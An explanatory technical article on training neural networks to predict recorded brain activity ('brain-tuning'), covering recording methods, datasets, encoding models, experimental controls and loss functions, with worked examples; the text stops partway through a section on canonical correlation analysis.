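# Training AI models on brain recordings

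## What it means to train a model on brain recordings

Training a model on brain recordings means teaching an artificial neural network to predict or imitate measured brain activity. For example, a speech model, a network that turns sound into numbers useful for recognising words, can be given the same recorded story as a person in a brain scanner. A small added layer uses the model's numbers to predict how active each spot in the person's brain was at each moment. An optimisation procedure then changes the model's own weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, to bring the predictions closer to the scan. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, did this with three families of speech models and eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. They named the procedure brain-tuning, meaning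 further training of a pretrained model with brain recordings as part of the target. Because the scan is only a target, the trained model still needs only sound as input.

The procedure changes the model's internal representation of the sound. Wav2vec 2.0, one of the speech models in that experiment, cuts sound into slices of 20 milliseconds and passes them through 12 layers, each of which produces 768 numbers for every slice. Those numbers are the representation at that layer. A single number may not mean anything to a human reader, but the pattern they form affects what later layers can do. If "divine" and "divide" produce nearly the same pattern because they sound alike, later layers will have trouble treating them as words with different meanings. A brain has representations in the same loose sense, since hearing a word produces a pattern of activity across many places at once.

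### What the recordings measure

Researchers can observe that pattern only through instruments, and every instrument loses some of its detail. *Linguistics and human brain* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of computational work on language, compares the main methods as follows.

| Method | What it picks up | Detail in space | Detail in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Changes in blood oxygen | Millimetres | Seconds |
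| EEG (electroencephalography) | Electric potentials on the scalp | Centimetres | Milliseconds |
| MEG (magnetoencephalography) | Magnetic fields outside the head | Under a centimetre | Milliseconds |
| Implanted electrodes (ECoG on the brain's surface, SEEG in its depth) | Electric potentials in nearby tissue | Millimetres | Under a millisecond |
| Microelectrodes | Firing of single neurons or small groups | Single neurons | Single spikes |

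An fMRI scanner detects neural firing indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use oxygen, the body sends more fresh blood than they need, and the resulting change in blood oxygen alters the magnetic signal. Each image contains one value for each voxel, a small block of tissue. *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) used data in which a voxel measured 3 millimetres along each side and every participant had 50,000 to 60,000 voxels in the grey matter. The blood response peaks 5 to 8 seconds after the neurons fire. The participants read two words a second, so the responses to neighbouring words overlap and fMRI cannot separate them.

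EEG and MEG follow electrical activity directly, but sensors outside the head can detect it only when large groups of neurons act in synchrony. The skull and scalp blur the electric signal, so EEG gives only a rough idea of where the activity came from. Magnetic fields pass through almost undistorted, but MEG picks up little from deep structures or from currents that point straight out towards the skull. Both methods can record rapid changes. Schwartz and colleagues' data came from an MEG machine that took 1,000 samples a second from 306 sensors. Even after the researchers reduced this to one value per sensor every 25 milliseconds, each word had 6,120 values.

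Implanted electrodes avoid most of this blurring, but they require surgery. Surgeons place them for medical reasons, mainly to find where a patient's epileptic seizures begin, so they cover only the regions needed for the diagnosis. One contact picks up the summed activity of neurons across several cubic millimetres, according to the review *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*. Finer wires can record single cells. Darcher, Gerken and colleagues (2026), in *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie*, published recordings from 2,286 neurons in 29 patients. Researchers can sample neurons far more densely in animals. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used two-photon imaging, a microscope technique, to record roughly 8,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice.

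A recording's resolution is only one of the things that determine how much it can teach a model. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) set a benchmark of 10 bits per second for recordings meant to supplement training data. They thought several methods could conceivably reach it, including implanted electrodes, fMRI and functional ultrasound, which tracks blood flow with sound waves. They regarded fMRI more as a proof of concept than as a method to scale up, because every extra hour of recording needs a dedicated room, technicians and coolant for the magnet.

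### Scoring the match between a model and a brain

To find out how well a model matches a brain, researchers fit an encoding model: a function, usually linear, that predicts recorded brain responses from the model's internal activity. Write *z* for the list of numbers at one layer and *y* for the response of one voxel. The encoding model predicts

ŷ = w · z + b,

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *z*, and *b* is a constant. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, who evaluated more than 600 vision models on eight sets of recordings, fit the weights by ridge regression. This method minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights, which keeps the fit from chasing noise. They then score the predictions on stimuli that played no part in the fitting.

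Researchers restrict the mapping to linear functions because a sufficiently flexible function could compute brain-like responses from almost any description of a stimulus, even the raw sound wave. A high score would then reflect the function more than the model. Gokce and colleagues say that their linear mapping measures the brain-relevant structure directly accessible in the model's activity, and that a more complex mapping could predict more.

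The readout is an added layer that turns the model's internal activity into predicted brain responses. When researchers only want to measure a finished model, they freeze its weights and fit only the readout. In brain-tuning, they also use the prediction error to update the model's weights. To check whether brain-tuning worked, Moussa and colleagues then fit a new encoding model to the tuned network and test it on a held-out part of the recordings.

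The usual score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and recorded responses. It equals 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Scale doesn't affect the score, so predictions that are always half the recorded response still score 1.

Real scores stay well below 1, partly because the recordings are noisy. A voxel responds somewhat differently each time the same person hears the same story, and no function of the story can predict that difference. Researchers use such repeats to estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation any model could reach given the noise, and divide the raw correlation by it. If the predictions for a voxel correlate at 0.30 with the recording and the ceiling is 0.60, the normalised score is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. In a cleaner voxel with a ceiling of 0.90,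 the same raw correlation would give only 0.33. A normalised score of 0.50 means that the model explains a quarter of the predictable variance, not half, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation (here 0.09 out of an attainable 0.36).

Researchers can also compare a model with a brain without using a readout. They show a person or an animal a set of images and record how similar the patterns of brain activity are for every pair. These values form a representational similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per image. Pictures of a wolf and a dog might get a high value, and pictures of a wolf and a teapot a low one. Researchers then make the same kind of table from the model's responses to the same images and compare the two cell by cell, without deciding which artificial unit corresponds to which neuron. The tables grow quickly with the number of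 images. Li and colleagues used 5,000, which makes about 12.5 million distinct pairs.

### Brain alignment, value alignment and three aims

Both kinds of comparison measure brain alignment, which is how well a model's internal activity predicts, or matches the structure of, brain activity recorded for the same stimuli. In AI safety, alignment means that a system's goals and conduct fit what people want from it, which brain alignment does not by itself measure. Two listeners may disagree about whether to admire or despise the swindler in a story, but both have to recognise the words and follow the plot, so a model could predict much of the activity in either brain without any disposition for or against swindling. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a model can predict neural responses well without sharing the brain's algorithms, learning history or biological machinery.

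People train on brain recordings with three aims, and they need different evidence for each. Many neuroscientists want a better model of the brain, one they can probe in ways they cannot probe a person. For them, better prediction of new recordings is itself the goal. Gokce and colleagues, who share this aim, found that adding ordinary training data and computing power raised models' alignment with the brain only up to a plateau, and that adding recordings to the training brought consistent but moderate further gains.

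Engineers instead hope that training on brain recordings will produce better AI. They think a recording may carry information that labels and text lack, such as which differences between two images a visual system ignores. Better prediction of brain activity is at most a hint that the training has worked. The model has to improve on downstream tasks, the ordinary tasks such as recognising speech or objects that researchers use to test it after brain-tuning.

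A more ambitious aim is to make AI safer. Mineault and colleagues include fine-tuning on brain data among their proposals, hoping it will produce systems that cope with unfamiliar inputs and do what people mean. They also warn that a naive copy of the human brain would reproduce its weaknesses. Showing that fine-tuning achieves this aim would require evidence of how the systems behave, which neither a correlation with voxels nor a speech-recognition score provides.

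### From comparing models with brains to training on them

Schwartz and colleagues trace a line of work, beginning in 2008, that compared numerical representations of words and sentences from already trained language models with fMRI or MEG recordings. Few researchers used the recordings to change the representations. Fyshe and colleagues did so in 2014, when they built word vectors constrained to also predict brain activity.

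*Using human brain activity to guide machine learning* (Fong, Scheirer and Cox, 2018) used fMRI to decide how much an image classifier should learn from each picture. The data came from one adult who had viewed 1,386 photographs of natural scenes. The researchers first trained a classifier on the voxels alone to tell whether the person was looking at, say, an animal. For each clear example, they used the probability it gave as a weight *c* between 0 and 1. They then trained another classifier on features of the images. Ordinary training for this type of classifier applies a penalty of max(0, 1 − *z*) to each picture, where *z* is large when the answer is right by a wide margin. Fong and colleagues multiplied that penalty by 1 + *c*, so the penalty for a mistake could be up to twice as large on a picture with a strong animal-like brain response. At test time the classifier received only images,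 without brain data.

Accuracy rose for all four categories tested, which were humans, animals, buildings and foods. It rose more with older, hand-designed image features than with features from a trained neural network, which suggests that the network's features already captured some of the information in the weights. The choice of brain region also mattered. Of the 64 combinations of regions that included one known to respond to bodies, 63 gave above-average accuracy at detecting humans with the hand-designed features. However, the scans contributed only one number per picture, and pictures with large weights tended to show one dominant object, so someone rating the pictures for clarity might have supplied similar weights. The method also changed only the boundary between categories, not the image features.

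Two studies from 2019 used brain recordings to shape a model's internal representations directly. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on its normal task and added a penalty for differences between its similarity matrix and one they had derived from mouse visual cortex. Schwartz and colleagues took BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and fine-tuned it to predict fMRI and MEG recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Most later work builds on one of these two designs, matching similarities or predicting responses.

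### Three controls

A brain-tuned model may beat the original on a downstream task for reasons that have nothing to do with the brain. Brain-tuning also gives the model extra training steps, new stimuli and a rich numerical target, and any of these could help by itself. Researchers separate these explanations by training comparison models that keep some parts of the brain-tuning setup and replace others.

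Permuting the recordings changes only how they are paired with the stimuli. Moussa and colleagues kept the stories, voxels and training settings the same, but matched each stretch of audio with fMRI responses to a different stretch. They moved the responses in blocks, which preserves the slow rhythm of the signal within each block. If the correctly paired model does better than the permuted one, the benefit cannot come from extra training steps or from the general statistics of fMRI data. Some benefit can remain after scrambling, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, where even a shuffled similarity matrix made the classifier somewhat more resistant to noise. Wrong targets can also damage a model, so the comparison must include the original model without brain training to check whether the permuted one just got worse.

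Training on the stimuli alone tests whether exposure to the stories explains the improvement. Researchers continue the speech model's original training, such as filling in masked stretches of sound, on the same stories but without brain recordings. If this model improves as much as the brain-tuned one, the extra hours of stories would explain the gain. Permuted recordings are a weaker test of this because the model also trains on bad targets, which make it worse.

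The most demanding comparison trains the model on targets from another AI model instead of brain recordings. Moussa and colleagues replaced the fMRI responses with the internal activity of a larger speech model, Whisper Medium, on the same audio, and in further runs with that of the text models GPT-2 and Llama 2. Li and colleagues did something similar with a pretrained vision network. This tests whether any informative description of the stimulus would work as well as the brain recordings. If the substitute does equally well, the brain signal may still be informative, but it can be replaced by something that costs far less than hours in a scanner. If the brain recordings do better, the strength of that evidence depends on the substitute, since a weak one is easy to beat.

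The choice of substitute also matters because activity in auditory cortex tracks acoustic features of speech. A correctly paired recording therefore carries information about both the sound and the meaning of the words. Permutation destroys both, so it can show that the match between recording and stimulus helped, but not which kind of information was responsible.

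## From a recording to a training target

To brain-tune a speech model, researchers need stretches of sound paired with the brain activity that followed them. A scanning session produces a soundtrack and a series of brain images taken about two seconds apart, each reflecting several seconds of earlier speech. Researchers match the images to the sound in several steps, and anything they filter out in the process cannot affect the model.

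### Pairing sound with brain images

Moussa and colleagues used recordings of people listening to 27 stories from the *Moth Radio Hour* podcast, with 11,543 images per person. LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023) published the recordings in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*. They played one of the stories in all five listening sessions, so only about 10,300 of each person's images show a response to something the person hadn't heard before.

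LeBel and colleagues also cleaned the images by realigning them to correct for head movement, subtracting slow drift in the signal, and cutting 20 seconds from both ends of every scan, where the start and end of the sound disturb the measurement. Then they rescaled each voxel's signal to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Without that step, a model trained on squared error would learn mostly from the voxels with the largest variance.

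At any moment, the speech model's input is the preceding 16 seconds of sound. Moussa and colleagues moved this window along each story in steps of 0.1 seconds, which gives about 20 windows for every brain image. They reduced the resulting values to one set per image with a Lanczos filter, which takes a weighted average of the values around the time of each image. The filter removes changes too fast for the scanner to follow, which, with an image every two seconds, are those that rise and fall more often than once in four seconds. LeBel and colleagues point out that with a simpler method, a plain average over each two-second interval, a tiny shift in a word's timing could move it from one image to the next. With the Lanczos filter, a word on the boundary counts equally towards both images.

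To allow for the slow blood response, Moussa and colleagues used a finite impulse response model that spans 10 seconds, or five images. This model doesn't assume a fixed delay. It gives the encoding model five copies of the speech model's numbers, each from two seconds further back, and fits separate weights to each copy:

ŷ(t) = w₁ · z(t − 2) + w₂ · z(t − 4) + … + w₅ · z(t − 10) + b.

Here *t* is the time of the image, and *z*(*t* − 4) is the representation four seconds earlier. A voxel whose blood flow peaks after six seconds tends to get its largest weights in *w*₃. For a layer with 768 numbers, each voxel needs 3,840 weights, so ridge regression's penalty on large weights matters a lot.

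In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) kept this procedure for scoring models but used a simpler one for training them. They cut the sound into two-second pieces and joined each to the eight seconds before it, so that every image had one 10-second clip. They then averaged the model's output over the whole clip before the readout predicted the voxels. Because the readout cannot weight early and late moments differently, any adjustment for the delay has to happen inside the network.

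### Choosing voxels and regions

Each person in the Moth recordings has roughly 90,000 voxels in or near the cortex, according to *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, a study that used recordings of the same kind. Many of them hardly respond to stories. To find the reliable ones, researchers use the story that everyone heard five times. They average the responses over each half of the repeats and calculate the correlation *r* between the two averages. For positive *r*, LeBel and colleagues' formula for the noise ceiling simplifies to

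noise ceiling = √(2r / (1 + r)).

Moussa and colleagues kept voxels with a ceiling above 0.4, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person. It is not entirely clear how strict this threshold was, because their formula gives a correlation but they describe the ceiling as an amount of explainable variance. A voxel reaches 0.4 when *r* is about 0.09 if the ceiling is a correlation, or about 0.25 if it is explainable variance. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* used a lower threshold and accepted voxels in which the average response explained at least 5 percent of the variance.

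Leaving out unreliable voxels gives the model a cleaner signal. If 90 percent of a voxel's variance is noise, even a perfect prediction leaves 90 percent of the squared error, and with only a few hours of data the model will partly fit the noise. But the filter can also discard useful voxels, because it measures reliability during a single ten-minute story. LeBel and colleagues warn that a voxel may look poorly predicted only because the test story lacks whatever it responds to. For example, a voxel that responded mainly to descriptions of places might look unreliable in a story with few of them. A high ceiling also doesn't mean that a voxel has much to do with language, since a response to loudness can be just as repeatable as a response to meaning.

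Researchers can narrow the target further by selecting brain regions. They can locate these regions with an atlas or by testing each person separately. Moussa and colleagues used an atlas that divides each hemisphere into 180 areas. LeBel and colleagues found each participant's auditory cortex by playing the same minute of music, speech and a babbling brook ten times and marking the voxels that responded consistently.

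The choice of brain regions changes what the model learns because the training error is summed over voxels, so larger regions count for more. Moussa and colleagues say they took their final set of voxels from the auditory cortex and the much larger late language regions, which are thought to process meaning. They expect, but did not test, that training on the auditory cortex alone would not improve the model's grasp of meaning and that training on the language regions alone would damage its handling of speech sounds. Moussa and Toneva later described the same experiment as using the whole cortex, so the restriction may have been looser than the original paper suggests.

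Some researchers train on averages over small areas instead of selecting voxels. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (Ying, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used brain recordings from people watching films, with one value for each of 1,000 areas across the brain. Averaging reduces noise and makes the readout much smaller, but it erases any pattern finer than an area.

### Why whole stories are held out

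Consecutive images in the Moth data are not independent samples, because their 16-second windows share 14 seconds of sound and the blood response to a single word spreads over several images. The 10,300 distinct images correspond to only about 1,300 non-overlapping windows.

This matters most when researchers divide the data into training and test sets. If they picked test images at random, nearly every one would have a neighbour in the training set with almost the same sound and brain activity, and a model could score well by memorising those neighbours. Moussa and colleagues avoided this by dividing the recordings by story. They trained on 24 stories, used two to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining one. LeBel and colleagues similarly recommend choosing the ridge penalty by holding out unbroken chunks of the training data. Each chunk is 40 images, or 80 seconds, several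 times longer than the blood response.

A test story that the model has not trained on may still resemble the training stories. The Moth stories are all autobiographical monologues told to an audience, and a single test story is a small sample of them. Ying and colleagues' data allowed a harder test because their participants had watched seven seasons of the sitcom *Friends* as well as films unlike the training material. The best single model's predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.327 on a season it had not trained on, but at only 0.228 on the films.

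### Pictures, repeats and electrodes

In most experiments with pictures, each response belongs to one picture. In fMRI, the blood responses to successive pictures still overlap, so researchers fit a regression that estimates how strongly each voxel responded to each picture. This produces a table with one row per picture, one column per voxel, and no time axis. Researchers can then split the data by picture, as long as they keep all showings of the same picture on the same side of the split.

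Researchers often show each picture several times and average the responses. Suppose the signal in a voxel has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 3. Signal then makes up a quarter of the variance in a single response. Averaging three responses cuts the noise variance to 1, so signal makes up half. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large fMRI collection, each person saw a picture up to three times. Showing every picture three times means that only a third as many different pictures fit in the same scanning time.

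Stories make this trade-off harder because each repeat takes ten minutes or more. *The human language processing system straightens natural speech* analysed only stories that people had heard at least four times, which left three stories. LeBel and colleagues repeated one story and played the other 26 once each. Moussa and colleagues used these recordings, so they trained mostly on single responses, without averaging over repeats to reduce the noise.

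Electrode recordings need no correction for blood flow. Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to a picture within about a tenth of a second, so researchers choose a time window, for example from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the picture appears, and count the spikes in it. Twelve spikes in that 100-millisecond window equal a firing rate of 120 per second. The training target is one number per electrode and picture, usually averaged over repeats, so a model cannot learn from it how the response changes within the window. Gokce and colleagues used the macaque recordings known as TVSD, which contain multi-unit activity (the combined firing of neurons near an electrode) from an early, an intermediate and a late stage of the visual system.

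### Combining several people

Brains differ in shape and in number of voxels, so voxel 20,000 in one person has no natural counterpart in another. Moussa and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate model for each participant, but each model learned from only one person's recordings.

Gokce and colleagues used one network for all participants, with a separate readout for each person and region. Voxels therefore don't have to be matched across people, but each new person needs a new readout.

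Moussa and Toneva instead matched the brains, using FreeSurfer to project everyone's images onto a common cortical surface and keeping about 30,000 points in the auditory and language regions. They could then use a single readout for every participant, and people did not all have to hear the same stories. Because the match is anatomical, the same point may still respond to somewhat different things in different people. A shared response model addresses this by finding patterns that people have in common, but it compresses the data and makes it harder to control which brain regions are included.

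Moussa and Toneva trained on the three people with the most recordings. In LeBel and colleagues' quality checks, these three also had the most repeatable responses. Any advantage of this pooled model over the earlier single-person ones may therefore come partly from cleaner data. A fair comparison needs models trained separately on each of the same three people, which Moussa and Toneva also made.

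Once everyone's responses lie on the same surface, researchers can also average them across people. Moussa and Toneva found that it worked better to train on each person's responses in turn, and suggested that averaging may discard information specific to individuals. The arithmetic of squared error makes that explanation doubtful. Let *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ be three people's responses to the same sound at the same point, ȳ their average, and ŷ the shared readout's prediction. Then

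(y₁ − ŷ)² + (y₂ − ŷ)² + (y₃ − ŷ)² = 3(ȳ − ŷ)² + C,

where *C* does not depend on the prediction. The best prediction is the average response either way. Training on one person at a time may help because the model makes three updates where it would otherwise make one, but a single shared prediction cannot express how one listener differs from another.

### How much data there is

The main public datasets divide scanner time very differently between people and stimuli.

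| Dataset | Species | Method | Participants | Stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moth Radio Hour | Human | fMRI | 8 | 27 spoken stories; three people heard more than 80 |
| *Harry Potter* chapter | Human | fMRI, MEG | 8 in the public fMRI data | One chapter, about 5,200 words |
| Narratives | Human | fMRI | 345 | 27 spoken stories, 4.6 hours |
| Natural Scenes Dataset | Human | fMRI | 8 | About 70,000 pictures |
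| THINGS | Human | fMRI, MEG | 3 (fMRI), 4 (MEG) | 8,640 pictures (fMRI), 22,248 (MEG) |
| TVSD | Macaque | Implanted electrodes | 2 | 22,248 pictures |
| CNeuroMod | Human | fMRI | 4 in the part used here | 64.5 hours of video |

Narratives has by far the most participants, but little data from each. *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* (Nastase, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports 6.4 days of listening in total, or about 27 minutes per person. By contrast, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) uses 269 hours of CNeuroMod recordings from four people, or about 67 hours each. Training a separate model for each person is practical with CNeuroMod but hardly with Narratives, where researchers have to pool participants to get enough data.

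All of these datasets are small by machine learning standards. Two of the speech models that Moussa and colleagues tuned had trained on about 960 hours of audio, so the 6.4 hours of stories added less than 0.7 percent. The third, Whisper, had trained on 680,000 hours, roughly 100,000 times as much as the stories. The gap is even wider for text, since the Moth transcripts contain fewer than 79,000 words and large language models train on trillions.

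Hours of sound understate the information in a recording, because each image supplies tens of thousands of target values. With 40,000 voxels, the 10,300 distinct Moth images hold about 400 million numbers. That total greatly overstates the information, though, because neighbouring voxels respond alike, successive images overlap, and much of the rest is noise.

### Predicted responses in place of recordings

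A model that predicts brain responses could supply training targets for stimuli that nobody has seen or heard in a scanner. One candidate is TRIBE v2, which d'Ascoli and colleagues built at Meta to predict fMRI responses to video, sound and text. They trained it on 452 hours of recordings from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. Its predictions matched a group's average response better than most individual members' recordings did. This can happen because a single person's scan contains noise and individual quirks that largely cancel out in the average. Meta hopes that progress in this area will also help guide the development of AI systems.

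Researchers have already trained other models on predicted brain responses. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) used TRIBE v2 to generate artificial fMRI data for training decoders, which reconstruct pictures from brain activity. TRIBE v2 had learned from films and speech, so the researchers turned each picture into a three-second video, but these videos had no movement and were quite unlike the training data. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) adjusted a model of a person's visual responses so that it fit human judgments of which pictures look alike. It used the original model's predictions as a second target so that the adjusted copy would still predict brain activity.

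Neither experiment brain-tuned a vision or speech model for ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues came closer in their earlier work with mice, because they used a predictive model to remove noise from the recordings before training an image classifier on them.

Predicted responses also make it harder to tell where an improvement comes from. TRIBE v2 learns to predict brain responses from the internal activity of other pretrained AI models, including the video model V-JEPA 2, rather than from raw video and sound. A vision model tuned on its output would therefore learn partly from V-JEPA 2, and could improve for that reason alone. To find out whether the brain data had added anything, researchers would have to train a comparison model directly on the activity of those pretrained models.

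## Loss functions that pull a model towards the brain

A loss function measures the gap between a model's output and its target as a single number. At each training step, the computer calculates the gradient, which is how much that number would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The loss therefore determines what "closer to the brain" means. Researchers have used four main kinds, and each leaves the model free to change in different ways.

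### Predicting the responses

The most direct approach is to train the model so that a linear readout predicts the recording. For a batch of *N* stimuli, the squared-error loss is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖², where ŷᵢ = W zᵢ + b.

Here *y*ᵢ lists the responses of all voxels to stimulus *i*, *z*ᵢ is the model's representation of it, and *W* holds one row of readout weights per voxel. The double bars mean squaring every entry and adding them up. The gradient with respect to the representation is

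−(2/N) Wᵀ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ).

Each voxel's error thus pushes on each of the model's numbers in proportion to the readout weight that connects them, so a number that the readout ignores gets no push. The gradient changes the weights in the layer that feeds the readout and in the layers before it, but not in later layers. Gokce and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why training on early visual areas, which they paired with early layers, raised alignment less than training on late areas, since the later layers may have compensated for the changes.

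Researchers can also train on correlation instead of squared error:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − corr(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)).

Moussa and Toneva calculated this correlation across voxels at a single moment, so the model has to predict which voxels are more active than others, but not how strong the response is overall. The usual alignment score instead follows one voxel over time. If a model predicted the right spatial pattern at every moment but not how the pattern's strength changed over time, this loss would be zero and the alignment score could still be poor.

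That mismatch may help explain what happened when they compared losses. The correlation loss did best with up to about six hours of recordings, but then levelled off while squared error kept improving. A third loss, which combined cosine similarity with half the squared error, levelled off too. A weakness of squared error is that large errors dominate it. A response four standard deviations from the prediction adds 16 times as much to the loss as one that is one standard deviation away, even if a head movement caused the larger error.

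### When the readout does the model's work

Training can lower the prediction error by changing only the readout and not the model. Suppose one unit in a vision model gives 1 for a wolf, 2 for a dog and 3 for a teapot, while a voxel responds with 0, 0 and 3. The best linear readout is ŷ = 1.5z − 2, which predicts −0.5, 1 and 2.5, for a total squared error of 1.5. If the readout stays fixed, gradient descent lowers the unit's value for the dog and raises the other two. One step might take the values to 1.15, 1.7 and 3.15, which cuts the error to about 0.45. The unit's values for the wolf and the dog are now closer together, as the voxel's responses to them are.

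If a curve, ŷ = 1.5z² − 4.5z + 3, replaces the straight line, the readout predicts exactly 0, 0 and 3 from the original values. The error is zero, so the gradient is zero, and the unit's value for the dog stays halfway between its values for the wolf and the teapot. Moussa and Toneva found that readouts with two or more layers produced smaller gains in brain alignment than a single linear layer. One possible reason is that a more flexible readout can remove the error without changing the model, as it does here. Larger readouts also overfit more easily, which may contribute.

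A linear readout can do the same on a smaller scale. If the voxel had responded with 2, 4 and 6, doubling one readout weight would have been enough. Mulrooney and Brockmeier (2024), in *Contrastive Learning to Fine-tune Feature Extraction Models for the Visual Cortex*, write the ideal objective as two nested minimisations:

min over models [ min over W, b of E‖y − (Wz + b)‖² ],

where *E* stands for the average over stimuli. The inner step finds the best readout for a given model, and the outer step looks for the model that leaves the smallest error even then. Solving this exactly would mean refitting the readout after every change to the model, so researchers use one of two shortcuts.

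The first is to train the readout and the model together, as Moussa and Toneva did. A new readout starts with arbitrary weights, so early in training the gradient adapts the model to a readout that is still meaningless. The readout is also large, since mapping 768 numbers to 30,000 voxels takes about 23 million weights, roughly 40 times as many as the researchers allowed to change inside the speech model. A falling training loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed, and fitting a new readout is a better test.

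The second shortcut is to fit the readout first and then freeze it. Gokce and colleagues fitted theirs by ridge regression and then updated only the vision model. After an ordinary least-squares fit, a small rescaling or linear remixing of the model's activations cannot reduce the error, because the readout's weights are already optimal. The first update therefore targets only the error that no linear readout could remove. Ridge regression weakens this guarantee slightly because its penalty makes the predictions a little too small, so the model can reduce the error just by increasing its activations.

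A frozen readout also can't adapt as the model changes. If the model rearranges its units, the loss rises, even if a new readout would predict the brain recordings just as well. This penalty may help the model keep old abilities, but it can also block useful changes.

### Matching similarities

Researchers can avoid the readout by comparing how the model and the brain relate stimuli to one another. For stimuli *i* and *j*, Li and colleagues used the loss

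L = [arctanh(Sᵢⱼ of the model) − arctanh(Sᵢⱼ of the brain)]².

*S*ᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two response patterns after the average pattern over all stimuli is subtracted from each. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the patterns' lengths, and it runs from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for patterns with the same proportions. Arctanh stretches the scale near both ends, so a mismatch between 0.86 and 0.96 adds about 40 times as much to the loss as one between 0 and 0.10.

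An example with two neurons and two artificial units shows how this works. Each number below is a difference from that neuron's or unit's average over a large set of pictures.

| Picture | Brain pattern | Model pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Dog | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Teapot | (4, −3) | (4, 3) |

Every pattern has length 5, so each similarity is the dot product divided by 25. For the wolf and the dog, the brain's similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96.

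| Pair | Similarity in the brain | Similarity in the model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and dog | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1.57 |
| Wolf and teapot | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Dog and teapot | 0.28 | 0.96 | 2.75 |

The average loss is 1.84. The largest part comes from the dog and the teapot, which the model represents almost identically, so the gradient mainly pushes those two patterns apart. Because the teapot's pattern lies between the other two, a small first step also moves the teapot closer to the wolf and the dog further from the wolf. The average loss falls, but the losses for the other two pairs rise.

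Some large changes to the model don't affect this loss. Rotating all three patterns by 90 degrees gives (0, 5), (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), which have the same three similarities. Doubling every number also changes nothing, because cosine similarity ignores length. For the same reason, doubling only the teapot's pattern, to (8, 6), has no effect if the averages stay the same. The model could respond far too strongly to teapots without any penalty, whereas a linear readout would give a different prediction for the teapot.

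However, this loss is sensitive to changes that a readout can cancel. If the second unit's values become ten times larger, the similarity of wolf and dog falls from 0.60 to 0.07, but a readout could cancel the change by dividing one weight by ten. Li and colleagues chose similarity matching for this reason, arguing that it constrains the model more tightly. It does so for the proportions between units, but the teapot example shows that it constrains the strength of individual responses less tightly.

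No single layer of their network clearly corresponded to the mouse's primary visual cortex, so they averaged the similarities from five layers, with trainable weights. Training usually gave all the weight to one layer, which they think was typically the easiest to change. In those runs, the loss constrained the other layers only indirectly.

Random noise makes each pattern longer but adds nothing, on average, to the dot product of two different patterns, so it pulls their similarity towards zero. If noise contributed as much as the signal to the squared length of the wolf and dog patterns, a true similarity of 0.96 would shrink to about 0.48 in a large population of neurons. The model would then learn to separate two animals that the brain treats as nearly alike. In Li and colleagues' recordings, similarities from single showings correlated at 0.39 with those averaged over repeats. After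 they removed noise with a predictive model, the correlation was 0.73. They also gave less weight to unreliable neurons.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all pairs at once. Put the model's centred responses in a matrix *Z* with one row per stimulus, and the brain's in a matrix *Y*. The tables *K* = *ZZ*ᵀ and *B* = *YY*ᵀ then hold the dot product of every pair, and

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ²).

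The loss is 1 − CKA. CKA uses dot products instead of cosines, so strong responses count for more, and doubling the teapot's pattern alone changes the result. Rotating all the patterns or rescaling them together still has no effect.

Without centring the three pictures again, the example gives a CKA of 0.80, which seems high for two systems that disagree about every pair. Much of that value comes from the diagonal, which compares each picture with itself. Removing the diagonal lowers the CKA to 0.61. Gokce and colleagues used CKA to measure alignment, not as a training loss, and chose a version that removes the diagonal and corrects for the bias.

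### Finding shared directions

Similarity matching gives the recorded neurons a lot of influence over the model. In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022) point out that an earlier study trained a whole network layer to imitate about 100 neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, and those neurons responded to only part of the visual field. Cosine similarity also weighted reliable and noisy neurons equally, and it could not capture a strongly non-linear relationship between the model and the brain.

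They instead used a method based on canonical correlation analysis, which looks for something the two systems share. It chooses one set of weights *a* for the model's numbers *x* and another set *b* for the neurons' responses *y*, so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ = aᵀΣₓᵧb / (√(aᵀΣₓₓa) × √(bᵀΣᵧᵧb)).

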